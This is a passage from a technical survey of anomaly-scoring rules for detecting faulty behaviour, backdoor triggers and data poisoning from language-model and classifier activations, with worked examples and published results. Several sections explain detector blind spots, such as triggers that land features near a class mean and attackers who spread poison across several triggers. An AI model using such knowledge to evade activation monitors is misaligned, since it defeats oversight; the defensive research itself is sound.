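Kamoi and Kobayashi considered the assumption implausible. A classifier's last layer compares features mostly by their direction, so each class tends to spread outwards from the origin in its own direction. They also replaced all the class means with a single overall mean, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers stayed at 0.939. At least in that test, the method's success did not come from information about the classes.

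Some published results for the method also depend on more than trusted data. On the same pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.991 by slightly perturbing each input before scoring it and taking a weighted average of scores from several layers. *Igeood* (2022) explains that the weights come from a classifier trained on a mixture of normal and OOD examples. Lee and colleagues report that the method kept its performance when they tuned it on training samples alone, but a reader comparing detectors should check which version produced a given number.

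*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter for prompts to language models in which the classes are safe and unsafe prompts rather than kinds of object. Each class has its own mean. A familiar kind of unsafe prompt gets a low anomaly score because it is close to the unsafe mean, and the filter's ordinary classifier is supposed to deal with it. Only prompts far from both means get a high score.

The class-conditional distance misses any anomaly whose features are near a class mean, even the mean of the wrong class. If a backdoor trigger moves a picture's features into the middle of the "airplane" cluster, the picture will score like a typical airplane.

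### Subtracting a background score

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the ordinary variation in irrelevant directions that can hide an anomaly. The method fits one more Gaussian to the whole trusted set, ignoring class labels. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class minus the squared distance under this background Gaussian. Up to constants, this is a log-likelihood ratio that compares how well the nearest class's Gaussian and the background Gaussian fit the input.

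For example, suppose two classes are centred on −5 and +5 along one feature, with a variance of 1 within each class. Another 100 features, also with variance 1, are unrelated to the class. On the first feature, the background Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An anomaly has a value of 0 on this feature and is normal on the rest. Its squared distance to either class is 25 plus the contribution of the other 100 features, which is typically 100, give or take 14. Because of this spread, the plain distance ranks the anomaly above a normal input only about 88% of the time. The background distance includes the same contribution from the 100 features, so subtracting it leaves 25 for the anomaly and about −1 for a typical normal input at +5. The relative distance therefore almost always ranks the two correctly.

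The subtraction also removes any anomaly confined to the shared features. If an input is 20 standard deviations from the mean on one of these 100 features, the deviation adds 400 to both distances and leaves the score unchanged.

Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies. The two datasets' features differed in the 120 directions of greatest variance and were similar in the rest. Using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. With features from BERT, an early language model, it raised the AUROC for spotting unsupported requests to a dialogue system from 0.75 to 0.92. After they fine-tuned BERT on the supported requests, however, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suspect fine-tuning had already removed most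 of the irrelevant variation.

These results seem to contradict those of Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the best signal in the low-variance directions that Ren and colleagues wanted to cancel. The two groups probably disagree because they tested different kinds of anomaly. House numbers look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, and such far anomalies change the features in directions where normal inputs barely vary. The photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are much alike, so for these near anomalies the same directions contain only noise. Someone who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect can't choose between the two rules from trusted data alone.

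The relative distance needs classes, which many trusted sets lack. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) introduces a simplified version for detecting harmful requests using only a collection of ordinary requests for help, which did not divide naturally into classes. This simplified relative distance is the full squared distance minus the diagonal squared distance. In the two-feature example, it is 4.2 − 8 = −3.8 for (2, 2) and 20 − 2 = 18 for (1, −1), so it separates the two points more widely than the full distance does.

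The simplified version measures how far an input breaks the usual correlations, so it can miss an anomaly that exaggerates a familiar pattern. For example, the point (10, 10) is ten standard deviations from the mean on both features, but it follows their correlation. Its full squared distance is 105 and its diagonal one is 200, so its score is 105 − 200 = −95. The trusted mean is the most typical input and has a score of 0, so (10, 10) gets a lower anomaly score than the mean. If the features are uncorrelated, every input has a score of 0.

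Results with the simplified version conflict. Bai and colleagues found that it beat the plain distance at every layer and model size they tested. Mallen and colleagues had earlier found it much worse than the plain distance, and Johnston and colleagues dropped it after finding the same in preliminary experiments on models with two answering rules. Nobody seems to have explained why the results differ. One possibility is that harmful requests break correlations between features, while switching to a faulty rule mostly moves activations along directions in which they already vary.

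### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

Every version that uses a full covariance matrix has to invert it, which is impossible with too few examples. The deviations of 500 trusted examples from their mean span at most 499 independent directions. In a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, that leaves at least 3,597 directions with an estimated variance of zero, and the formula divides by that variance.

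One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which *Igeood* describes as the usual choice when the covariance matrix lacks full rank. It ignores the directions with zero variance. This makes it possible to compute the distance, but a deviation of any size in those 3,597 directions has no effect on an anomaly's score.

The problem remains even with somewhat more examples than dimensions. If every direction had a true variance of 1, then 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions would give variance estimates from about 0.01 to 3.6. A normal input that deviates by 1 in the direction with the lowest estimate would appear to be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

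Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling the estimated variances towards their average. The builder replaces Σ with

(1 − α) Σ + α v I

where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each principal component keeps its direction, but its variance becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αv, which is positive for any α above 0. In the two-feature example, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 and their average is 1. With α = 0.1 they become 1.81 and 0.19, so the distances change from 2.05 and 4.47 to 2.10 and 3.24. The point (1, −1) is still the more unusual one, but by a smaller margin. At α = ⅓ the two distances are equal, and above that the ranking reverses.

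Too little shrinkage therefore leaves the score noisy, and too much hides the broken correlation. The builder can choose α without any anomalies by setting aside trusted examples and finding the value that gives them the highest density. At α = 1, the score is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the mean, multiplied by a constant. On text, *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) reports that every version of the Mahalanobis distance it tested beat Euclidean distance by a wide margin. With less training data, performance fell less for the version with a single mean than for the class-conditional one, presumably because it has fewer means to estimate.

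### Nearest neighbours

A detector can keep the trusted examples and measure how close a new input is to them, instead of fitting a distribution. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to the kth closest trusted example. It allows normal data to have any shape, including several clusters or a curved band, as long as the trusted set covers all of it.

Setting k above 1 gives some protection against mistakes in the trusted set. If the set mistakenly contains one example of bad behaviour and k is 1, a repeat of that behaviour scores close to zero. With k = 5, the set would have to contain at least five such examples for the repeat to score that low.

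Sun and colleagues compared this score with the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using five other image datasets as anomalies. The average AUROC was 0.946 for the nearest-neighbour score and 0.865 for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results varied widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance was better on house numbers, at 0.978 against 0.955, and far worse on photographs of places, at 0.696 against 0.899. They scaled all feature vectors to the same length first, and report that the nearest-neighbour score did not work well on raw features. They also point out that it avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

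The method's weakness is that straight-line distance treats all directions alike. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 100 on trusted data and another has 0.1. An anomaly that shifts the second feature by 1 moves it ten standard deviations but adds almost nothing to a distance that is usually in the tens or hundreds.

### Local outlier factor

Nearest-neighbour distance also doesn't account for how closely packed the neighbours are. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the local outlier factor for data whose clusters differ in density. A distance of 1 may be unusual near a tight cluster but normal near a loose one, so LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

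The definition has four steps:

1. The k-distance of a point o is the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour.
2. The reachability distance from p to o is the distance between them or the k-distance of o, whichever is larger. This stops tiny distances within a cluster from making the result erratic.
3. The local reachability density of p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its k nearest neighbours.
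4. The LOF of p is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of p.

A score near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a score well above 1 means the point's surroundings are emptier. The original method compares each point with the whole dataset, but an online detector compares each test point only with the trusted examples, so a group of similar anomalies can't make each other look normal.

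Suppose k = 2 and the trusted values are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 10, 12 and 14. The first three form a tight cluster and the last three a loose one. The test points 1.2 and 15 are each a distance of 1 from the nearest trusted value.

The two nearest neighbours of the test point 1.2 are 0.2 and 0.1. Their k-distances, 0.2 and 0.1, are smaller than their actual distances from the test point, 1.0 and 1.1, so the calculation uses the actual distances. These average 1.05, so the density of the test point is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The same calculation gives densities of 6.67 for 0.2 and 5 for 0.1, which average 5.83. The LOF is 5.83/0.95, or about 6.1.

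The neighbours of the test point 15 are 14 and 12, at distances of 1 and 3. The k-distance of 14 is 4, because its second-nearest neighbour is the point 10, so the reachability distances are 4 and 3, with an average of 3.5. The density at 15 is 1/3.5 = 0.29. The densities at 14 and 12 are 0.33 and 0.25, which also average 0.29, so the LOF is about 1.0.

The other rules put these two points in the opposite order. With k = 2, the nearest-neighbour score is 1.1 for the first point and 3 for the second. A single Gaussian has mean 6.05 and standard deviation 6.06, so the points lie 0.8 and 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. Changing the distance threshold would not fix this. The values 10, 12 and 14 all lie 2 from their nearest neighbour, so a threshold low enough to flag 1.2 would flag them too.

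LOF allows normal data to have many clusters of different densities, but it scores outliers near sparse clusters lower than equally distant ones near dense clusters. A test point at 8 is 2 below the loose cluster, in a gap with no trusted examples, but scores only 1.2. If a model's trusted behaviour is varied and thinly sampled in some area, anomalies near that area will go undetected.

LOF also depends heavily on k. With k = 3, the third neighbour of every trusted value in the tight cluster is a point from the other cluster, so all the k-distances rise to about 10. The LOF of the value 1.2 then falls from 6.1 to 1.0, and it no longer looks anomalous. To prevent this, k must be smaller than the number of examples in the smallest cluster, which the builder may not know.

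### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data. To build one tree, the program picks a feature at random, splits the trusted examples at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this on each part until every example is alone. A point far from the others usually takes fewer cuts to isolate than one in a crowded region. The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts over all the trees and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. With 256 examples per tree, c is about 10.2, so an input that averages 10.2 cuts scores 0.5 and one that averages 5 scores 0.71.

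An isolation forest assumes that a few features, taken one at a time, are enough to separate anomalies from most of the data. This is a bad match for activations. EleutherAI used forests of 20 trees. At about ten cuts per tree, scoring an input takes only about 200 feature checks, so with 4,096 activations, most would go unused. EleutherAI's published averages are for attribution effects, which have only 32 values per layer in Mistral 7B. Even there, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.805 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.849 for LOF.

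The forest also cannot measure how far an input lies outside the range of the trusted data. Every cut falls within that range, so an input beyond it always ends up on the same side as the most extreme trusted example. If the largest trusted value of a feature is 14, the forest cannot distinguish between 15 and 1,500.

### Density under a normalizing flow

If f is a normalizing flow's map from activations to the simple distribution, then

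log p(x) = log p_simple(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of f's derivatives at x. The second term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around x. The anomaly score is −log p(x).

A flow in principle assumes very little about the shape of normal data, but it has to learn that shape from examples, so its density can only be as good as the fit. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Gaussians with flows on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose slightly for the plain score, from 0.75 to 0.76, but fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for the relative score.

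The flow's training data also matters. Johnston and colleagues used a flow trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and its density had an average AUROC of 0.58 on their fine-tuned models. When they fitted a Gaussian to the flow's outputs on trusted questions and used Mahalanobis distance as the score, the average rose to 0.74. The gap was widest on addition problems, where density scored 0.48 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.99. A likely reason is that the flow's density measures how common an activation is in the base model generally. By that measure, an answer produced by the faulty rule may be no rarer than a correct one, even if it is easy to distinguish from the trusted answers.

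### Counting new features and out-of-range neurons

Johnston and colleagues recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active on at least one trusted example. They then scored each new input by counting its active features that were not on that list. An input with 32 active features, 3 of which were never active on trusted data, gets a score of 3.

This rule assumes that normal processing uses a fixed set of features and that all of them appear in the trusted data. It misses anomalies in which familiar features appear in a new combination or at an unusual strength, or in which a feature that should be active is absent. It can also raise false alarms on harmless inputs with rare features. A feature that is active on one normal input in 10,000 has an 82% chance of never appearing in 2,000 trusted examples, in which case the first normal input to activate it will count as partly new. On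 Llama 3.1 8B, the count had an average AUROC of 0.737, almost the same as the 0.729 for diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the same features.

*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary neurons. It records a range for each neuron's values on trusted data, such as the 1st to the 99th percentile. The anomaly score is the number of neurons outside their ranges. With 2,000 neurons and these percentiles, a normal input typically has about 40 neurons out of range. The detector stores only two numbers per neuron and uses values the model already computes.

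On 12 tabular datasets, RangeAD had an average AUROC of 0.79 with the worst of the three sizes of small classifier tested. The best of the other methods, an autoencoder, averaged 0.76 and took roughly 100 times as long to run. For detecting gunshots among city sounds, RangeAD had an AUROC of up to 0.91, against 0.80 for the next best method. On images, RangeAD was more consistent than an isolation forest. The forest separated animal-based optical illusions from ordinary photographs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but was at chance on photographs of space, where the best version of RangeAD reached 0.96.

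RangeAD checks one neuron at a time, so it detects an unusual combination of features only if the network contains neurons that are sensitive to that combination. In the two-feature example, the 1st and 99th percentiles of each feature are about −2.3 and +2.3, so neither (2, 2) nor (1, −1) is outside either range. But a later neuron may compute x₁ − x₂. Its trusted values would have a standard deviation of only 0.45 and a range of about −1.0 to +1.0, so its value of 2 at (1, −1) would count as a violation. RangeAD also misses an extreme value in a single neuron, because that counts as one violation however large it is.

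Hinkamp and colleagues found that RangeAD beat almost all the other methods even with an untrained classifier. Training improved the results further, but much of the method's success must come from checking many random combinations of the inputs rather than from anything the network learned.

### How much the choice of rule matters

The choice of scoring rule may matter less for language model activations than these differences suggest. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of LOF and 0.99 with that of the SAE count. When they changed the features as well as the rule, by applying LOF to attribution effects, the correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations fell to 0.60. They took this to suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions, but two detectors can have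 the same AUROC while failing on different inputs. Comparing their scores for individual inputs would be a better test, and would also show whether combining them could help.

Scoring rules differ more in performance on image classifiers, and some of these differences may be predictable. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured how tightly a classifier's features cluster around their class means and how well those means align with the weights of its last layer. Rules based on class means and decision boundaries did better when the clusters were tight and well aligned, while rules that use gradients or model the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when the clusters were looser.

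They then trained a predictor on one network architecture to recommend a shortlist of rules from these measurements alone, and applied it to another architecture. On average, the best rule on the shortlist fell short of the best available rule by 55–80% less than any single fixed rule did. This somewhat overstates the predictor's usefulness, because an operator without labelled anomalies wouldn't know which rule on the shortlist was best. The measurements also require class labels, so choosing a rule for a trusted set of conversations would require some substitute for them.

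## Scoring rules that also use unlabelled test data

An offline detector does not have to assume in advance where anomalies will lie, because it can look for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Suppose every feature has a variance of 1 on normal inputs, and a fraction p of the test inputs are anomalies that lie δ further along one direction. The variance of the whole test set along that direction is then

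1 + p(1 − p)δ²

and it stays at 1 in every other direction. If half the inputs are anomalies and δ is 3, the variance rises to 3.25, and the detector can measure this without any labels. The three offline rules that Johnston and colleagues tested all make use of such excess variance.

### Whitening

Raw variances are hard to compare because features have different scales. Say one feature has a variance of 0.01 on trusted data and 0.09 on test data, while another has a variance of 100 on both. The test data vary most along the second feature, but only the first has changed. Whitening puts both on the trusted data's scale:

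x̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ and Σ are the trusted mean and covariance. After this step the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the test variances become 9 and 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input is simply the squared length of x̃.

The covariance used for whitening has to describe normal data. If the detector whitened the test data with their own covariance, both test variances would be 1 and the first feature would no longer stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs an example where this matters. All the attacker's examples sit at one point, along a direction in which clean data vary little. Without whitening, a filter that looks for the direction of greatest variance misses them because the clean data vary more in other directions. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data doesn't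 help, because all directions then have the same variance and the filter effectively picks one at random.

### The likelihood ratio

Another approach is to fit one Gaussian to the trusted data and one to the test data, then compare how well each fits a given input. Johnston and colleagues divided the trusted likelihood by the test likelihood, so a low ratio indicated an anomaly. Inverting the ratio and taking logarithms gives a score that is higher for anomalies:

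2 log [p_test(x) / p_trusted(x)] = D²_trusted(x) − D²_test(x) + constant

where each D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance under one of the Gaussians.

There is a good argument for this ratio. If normal test inputs follow the same distribution as trusted ones, the test density is a mixture of (1 − p) parts trusted density and p parts anomaly density. Dividing by the trusted density gives

p_test / p_trusted = (1 − p) + p · (p_anomaly / p_trusted)

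The right-hand side increases with p_anomaly / p_trusted, which is the best possible score for ranking anomalies above normal inputs. With exact densities, the detector would therefore rank inputs as well as one built using the true anomaly distribution, without requiring the value of p.

Real detectors have only the two fitted Gaussians. In the whitened example, if both means are 0, D²_trusted is x₁² + x₂² and D²_test is x₁²/9 + x₂², so the score is their difference, (8/9)x₁². The point (3, 0) scores 8 and the point (0, 4) scores 0, although the second is further from the trusted mean. A direction with a whitened test variance of s has weight 1 − 1/s, which is 0.89 for a variance of 9 and 0.99 for a variance of 100. The rule therefore weights all strongly affected directions almost equally.

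A single Gaussian poorly describes a test set that contains two clusters. Suppose normal values centre on 0, anomalies make up half the test set and centre on 6, and both have a variance of 1. The test Gaussian then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 10, and the score, up to a constant, is x² − (x − 3)²/10. A value of 6 correctly receives a high score, 35.1. But a value of −3 scores 5.4, well above the −0.9 for a value of 0, even though −3 is on the opposite side of 0 from the anomalies.

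Both densities also require an invertible covariance matrix, and Johnston and colleagues had too few examples, relative to the number of activations, to obtain one. They therefore projected all the data onto the directions in which the trusted data had nonzero variance. Like the pseudo-inverse, this projection removes any anomaly confined to the other directions, even if it would have been clear in the test batch.

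Having too few test examples causes a different problem, because the detector fits the test Gaussian to the same inputs it scores. With 500 test inputs in 499 directions, the fit is so close that every input has the same D²_test. The likelihood ratio then ranks inputs exactly as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance does without the test batch.

### Fitting a mixture of two Gaussians

The mixture rule tries to separate the two clusters by expectation maximization, which alternates between assigning inputs to groups and refitting the groups:

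1. Fit the first Gaussian to the trusted data and the second to the test data. Give each group an equal share to begin with.
2. For each test input, compute the probability r that it belongs to the second group: r = πp₂ / [πp₂ + (1 − π)p₁], where p₁ and p₂ are the two densities at that input and π is the second group's share.
3. Refit both Gaussians, giving each input a weight of r in the second and 1 − r in the first. Set π to the average r.
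4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the Gaussians stop changing. Inputs that fit the second much better than the first get high anomaly scores.

For example, suppose the trusted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, and the test values are −1, 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7. The second Gaussian starts with a mean of 3 and a variance of 9.7. In the first round, r is 0.30 for the value 1 and almost exactly 1 for the three highest values. Refitting on the test values moves the second mean to 5.0 and reduces its variance to 5.7. By the third round, r for the value 1 has dropped to 0.07, and the refitted mean and variance are 5.9 and 1.3. The mean settles at 6, so the second Gaussian describes only the anomalies.

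In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the extra steps hardly changed the results. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, both rules had an average AUROC of 0.838. A likely reason is that the procedure gets stuck when there are many features. With 1,000 trusted inputs and 1,000 test inputs, 500 features each, and no anomalies, a typical test input has a squared distance of about 500 under the second Gaussian, which step 1 fitted to these same test inputs, but about 1,000 under the first. The odds that it belongs to the second group are roughly e²⁵⁰ to 1. The procedure therefore assigns every test input to that group, and refitting leaves the second Gaussian unchanged.

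### The quantum entropy score

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) develops a compromise between two simpler scores. The first, distance from the mean, can miss a group of outliers that share a small shift but are no further from the mean than other points. The second, distance along the direction of greatest variance, detects that group but misses outliers in other directions.

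Their method gives each principal component i a weight wᵢ. The weights sum to 1 and maximize

α Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

where sᵢ is the variance along component i. The first term favours components with high variance. The second is the entropy of the weights, which favours spreading them evenly, and α sets the balance. ("Quantum" refers to the matrix version of this entropy, which comes from physics.) The solution makes each weight proportional to exp(αsᵢ), and the anomaly score is the weighted sum of an input's squared distances along the components.

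SPECTRE, a 2021 defence against backdoors, applies the score to whitened data and rescales α:

score(x) = x̃ᵀ Q x̃ / tr(Q), where Q = exp[α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1)]

Here S is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖S‖ is its largest variance, and tr(Q) is the sum of the unnormalized weights. A component with variance s has an unnormalized weight of exp[α(s − 1)/(‖S‖ − 1)]. The top component therefore always has e^α times the weight of a component with no excess variance (s = 1), or about 55 times with SPECTRE's α = 4.

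In the example with whitened test variances of 9 and 1, the weights at α = 4 are 54.6 and 1, which become 0.982 and 0.018 after dividing by their sum. The point (3, 0) scores 9 × 0.982 = 8.8, and the point (0, 4) scores 16 × 0.018 = 0.3. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9 and 16, so the weighting reverses their ranking.

| α | Weights | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
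| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.982, 0.018 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| very large | 1, 0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

At α = 0 the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of features, and at very large α it is the squared distance along the top component. These two points swap ranks at α = 0.58. Without SPECTRE's rescaling, α = 4 would already give the top component e³² times the weight of the other component, so the right α would depend on how strong the anomalies were.

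The gain can be large when there are many features. In the earlier example with 1,000 features and a shift of 3 along one direction, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.56. The quantum entropy score with α = 4 reaches about 0.96 if the batch is large enough to estimate the variances accurately.

Using the top component alone would do slightly better there, but it is riskier. In one of SPECTRE's tests, a strong attack spread the poisoned examples over many directions, and the top component pointed 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. Plain distance worked well in that test but failed against a weaker attack whose poisoned examples varied mainly along one direction.

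### From poisoned training data to a trusted set

SPECTRE is a method for cleaning a training set that an attacker may have poisoned. It builds on *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), whose method removes the examples furthest along the top principal component of the unwhitened features. That earlier method works only if the attack causes more variation than the clean data have in any other direction.

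SPECTRE has no trusted set from which to compute a whitening covariance, so it estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated data. It repeatedly discards points that distort the estimate, and relies on poisoned examples being a small minority. SPECTRE then whitens all the data, computes the scores, and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender thinks the attacker added.

Johnston and colleagues reversed both assumptions because they had a trusted set and their test data contained many anomalies. They whitened with the trusted set's covariance, an adaptation EleutherAI credits to Erik Jenner. This version was EleutherAI's best offline detector on Mistral 7B, but EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that it performed poorly on Llama 3.1 8B outside arithmetic.

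A separate trusted set makes the covariance much easier to estimate, and common anomalies create more excess variance. But any harmless difference between the trusted and test environments can also create excess variance. SPECTRE does not have this weakness because it estimates what normal data looks like from the same batch that it scores.

### When the batch doesn't help

Rare anomalies barely change the variance. A shift of 3 adds 2.25 to the variance if half the test inputs are anomalies, but only 0.09 if 1% are. Chance variation can easily hide an increase that small. With 1,000 features and 1,000 normal test inputs, the largest sample variance in any direction will be about 4, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction.

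By a standard result in random matrix theory, the top component starts to align with the anomalies only when their excess variance is greater than √(d/n), for d features and n test inputs. This requires about 200 test inputs if half are anomalies, and about 126,000 if 1% are. Both figures assume the detector knows the trusted covariance exactly, so more test inputs are needed in practice.

Anomalies of many different kinds cause the same problem even if they are common. If 500 of 1,000 test inputs are anomalies but each is shifted by 3 in its own direction, each direction gains only about 0.009 in variance. As Dong and colleagues point out, such outliers can be found only by their greater distance from the mean, so Mahalanobis distance is the better choice. The quantum entropy score can handle a few kinds. If two kinds produce whitened variances of 9 and 8, the score at α = 4 gives their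 directions 55 and 33 times the weight of an unaffected one, while a score based on the top component ignores the second kind. An attacker can exploit this by using several triggers, each on a different group of poisoned examples.

The third failure occurs when a harmless shift causes the largest excess variance. Suppose the test questions vary much more in difficulty than the trusted ones, with a whitened variance of 16 along the difficulty direction, while a faulty answering rule produces a variance of 9 along a second direction. At α = 4 the weights are 0.87 and 0.13. A normal but hard question, 4 units out along the difficulty direction, scores 13.9, and an anomaly 3 units out along the second direction scores 1.2. Squared Mahalanobis distance already ranks the normal question as more anomalous, at 16 against 9, and using the test batch makes this error much worse.

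In EleutherAI's city-population plots, the first component corresponded to the faulty rule and the second to difficulty, but that order is not guaranteed in an unlabelled batch. A person could find out what the top component represents by reading the test inputs that score highest and lowest on it.

A shift that moves every test input by the same amount does less harm to the quantum entropy score, because it leaves the variance around the test mean, and therefore the weights, unchanged. It affects the likelihood ratio more, because that score also uses the difference between the two means. An extreme shift can make all three rules fail. Johnston and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on science questions whose correct answers were over 99% "true" in the trusted set and over 99% "false" in the test set. Averaged over layers, each rule's AUROC was slightly below 0.5. One possible explanation is that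 the model's activations looked more like the trusted data when the faulty rule led it to answer "true" than when it correctly answered "false".

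## What statistical theory says about anomaly scores

According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which one of the offline rules tries to estimate. If p(x) is the density of normal inputs with features x and q(x) is the density of anomalies, then flagging the inputs with the largest q(x)/p(x) gives the highest true positive rate of any test with the same false positive rate. This holds at every false positive rate, so ranking inputs by the ratio also gives the highest AUROC.

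An online detector can estimate p from the trusted set but has no data for estimating q. Its score will suit some anomalies better than others, so choosing a scoring rule implicitly means guessing what the anomalies will be like.

### The guess behind a density threshold

The usual method flags inputs whose density p(x) under the training distribution is low. This is equivalent to ranking inputs by the Neyman–Pearson ratio q(x)/p(x) with the anomaly density q held constant. The method is therefore optimal for anomalies that are equally likely to land anywhere in the feature space. If p is Gaussian, it is also optimal for anomalies from a wider Gaussian with the same centre and correlations. Neither case covers anomalies caused by a faulty answering rule that shifts activations consistently in one direction.

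Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with a single feature that has mean 0 on normal inputs, mean 2 on anomalies, and variance 1 on both. The logarithm of q/p is 2x − 2, so the best score is x itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. The true density of normal inputs gives only 0.86, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A badly wrong model that puts the normal mean at −10 does better than the true density because it ranks almost every pair of inputs by x. But if the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08, while the true density would still give 0.86.

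Li and colleagues found a similar effect with the features of an image classifier. Detection improved steadily as they replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix, although this made the model of normal data worse. This replacement doesn't always help, since Euclidean distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance on text.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that even a score computed from the exact density of normal inputs can't detect some anomalies. Many different inputs generally get the same score, so some anomalies have exactly the same distribution of scores as normal inputs, which makes the AUROC 0.5. Suppose normal inputs follow a round two-dimensional Gaussian and the score is distance from the centre. If anomalies had the same distribution of distances but all lay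 due east of the centre, the score couldn't detect them, even though they would be obvious on a plot. The proof concerns inputs judged one at a time, so it doesn't apply to an offline detector, which could find the shared direction in a batch.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A constant q represents a different guess in different units of measurement. Suppose a feature is a waiting time in minutes, with density e^(−x) on normal data. A wait of 0.01 minutes has density 0.99 and a wait of 5 minutes has density 0.007, so a density threshold flags the long wait first.

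Now suppose the detector records the logarithm of the wait. Allowing for stretching, as with a normalizing flow, the density of the new feature z = f(x) is

p_z(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

For the logarithm, f′(x) = 1/x, so the new density is x·e^(−x). This gives 0.010 for the short wait and 0.034 for the long one, so the short wait is now more anomalous.

The cumulative distribution function, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x), gives the share of normal waits shorter than x. Its derivative is e^(−x), so if the detector records F(x) instead of x, the density of the recorded values is e^(−x)/e^(−x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The two waits become 0.01 and 0.993, and a density threshold cannot separate them. The values can still be converted back to minutes, so no information has been lost.

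Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, with unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates shouldn't affect which inputs count as anomalies. Density-based methods violate this principle. For almost any positive score, an invertible change to a single coordinate can make the density equal to that score at every point.

Mapping the data to a familiar distribution, as a normalizing flow does, doesn't make density a reliable anomaly score. Le Lan and Dinh showed how to rearrange a space of two or more features so that the overall distribution stays exactly the same while a chosen normal point and a chosen anomaly swap densities. Knowing that transformed activations follow a Gaussian therefore isn't enough to determine which inputs should land near its centre.

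The ratio q/p does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. But using it requires an explicit guess about q. The alternative is to find features in which a constant q is a sensible guess, so the choice of features matters a great deal. Applying the same density threshold formula to attribution effects and to raw activations implies different assumptions about anomalies. Mahalanobis distance removes only some of this dependence on features, since it stays the same when they are rescaled or rotated but changes when they are replaced by their logarithms.

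### Typical inputs and dense regions

With many features, an unusual input can have high density even in sensible coordinates. For 1,000 independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every feature is 0. But the squared distance from that point to an input drawn from this distribution averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Mahalanobis distance would therefore give an input with every feature near 0 close to the lowest possible anomaly score, even though such an input would be extremely unusual.

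The difference between typical inputs and dense regions seemed a possible explanation for some failures of density models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify inputs like the training data, after models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to images of house numbers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a flow trained on pictures of clothing that did the same for handwritten digits. A typicality test is meant to catch such inputs by flagging any whose log-density is much lower or much higher than the average for normal data. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proposed another test based on the same difference between typical inputs and dense regions.

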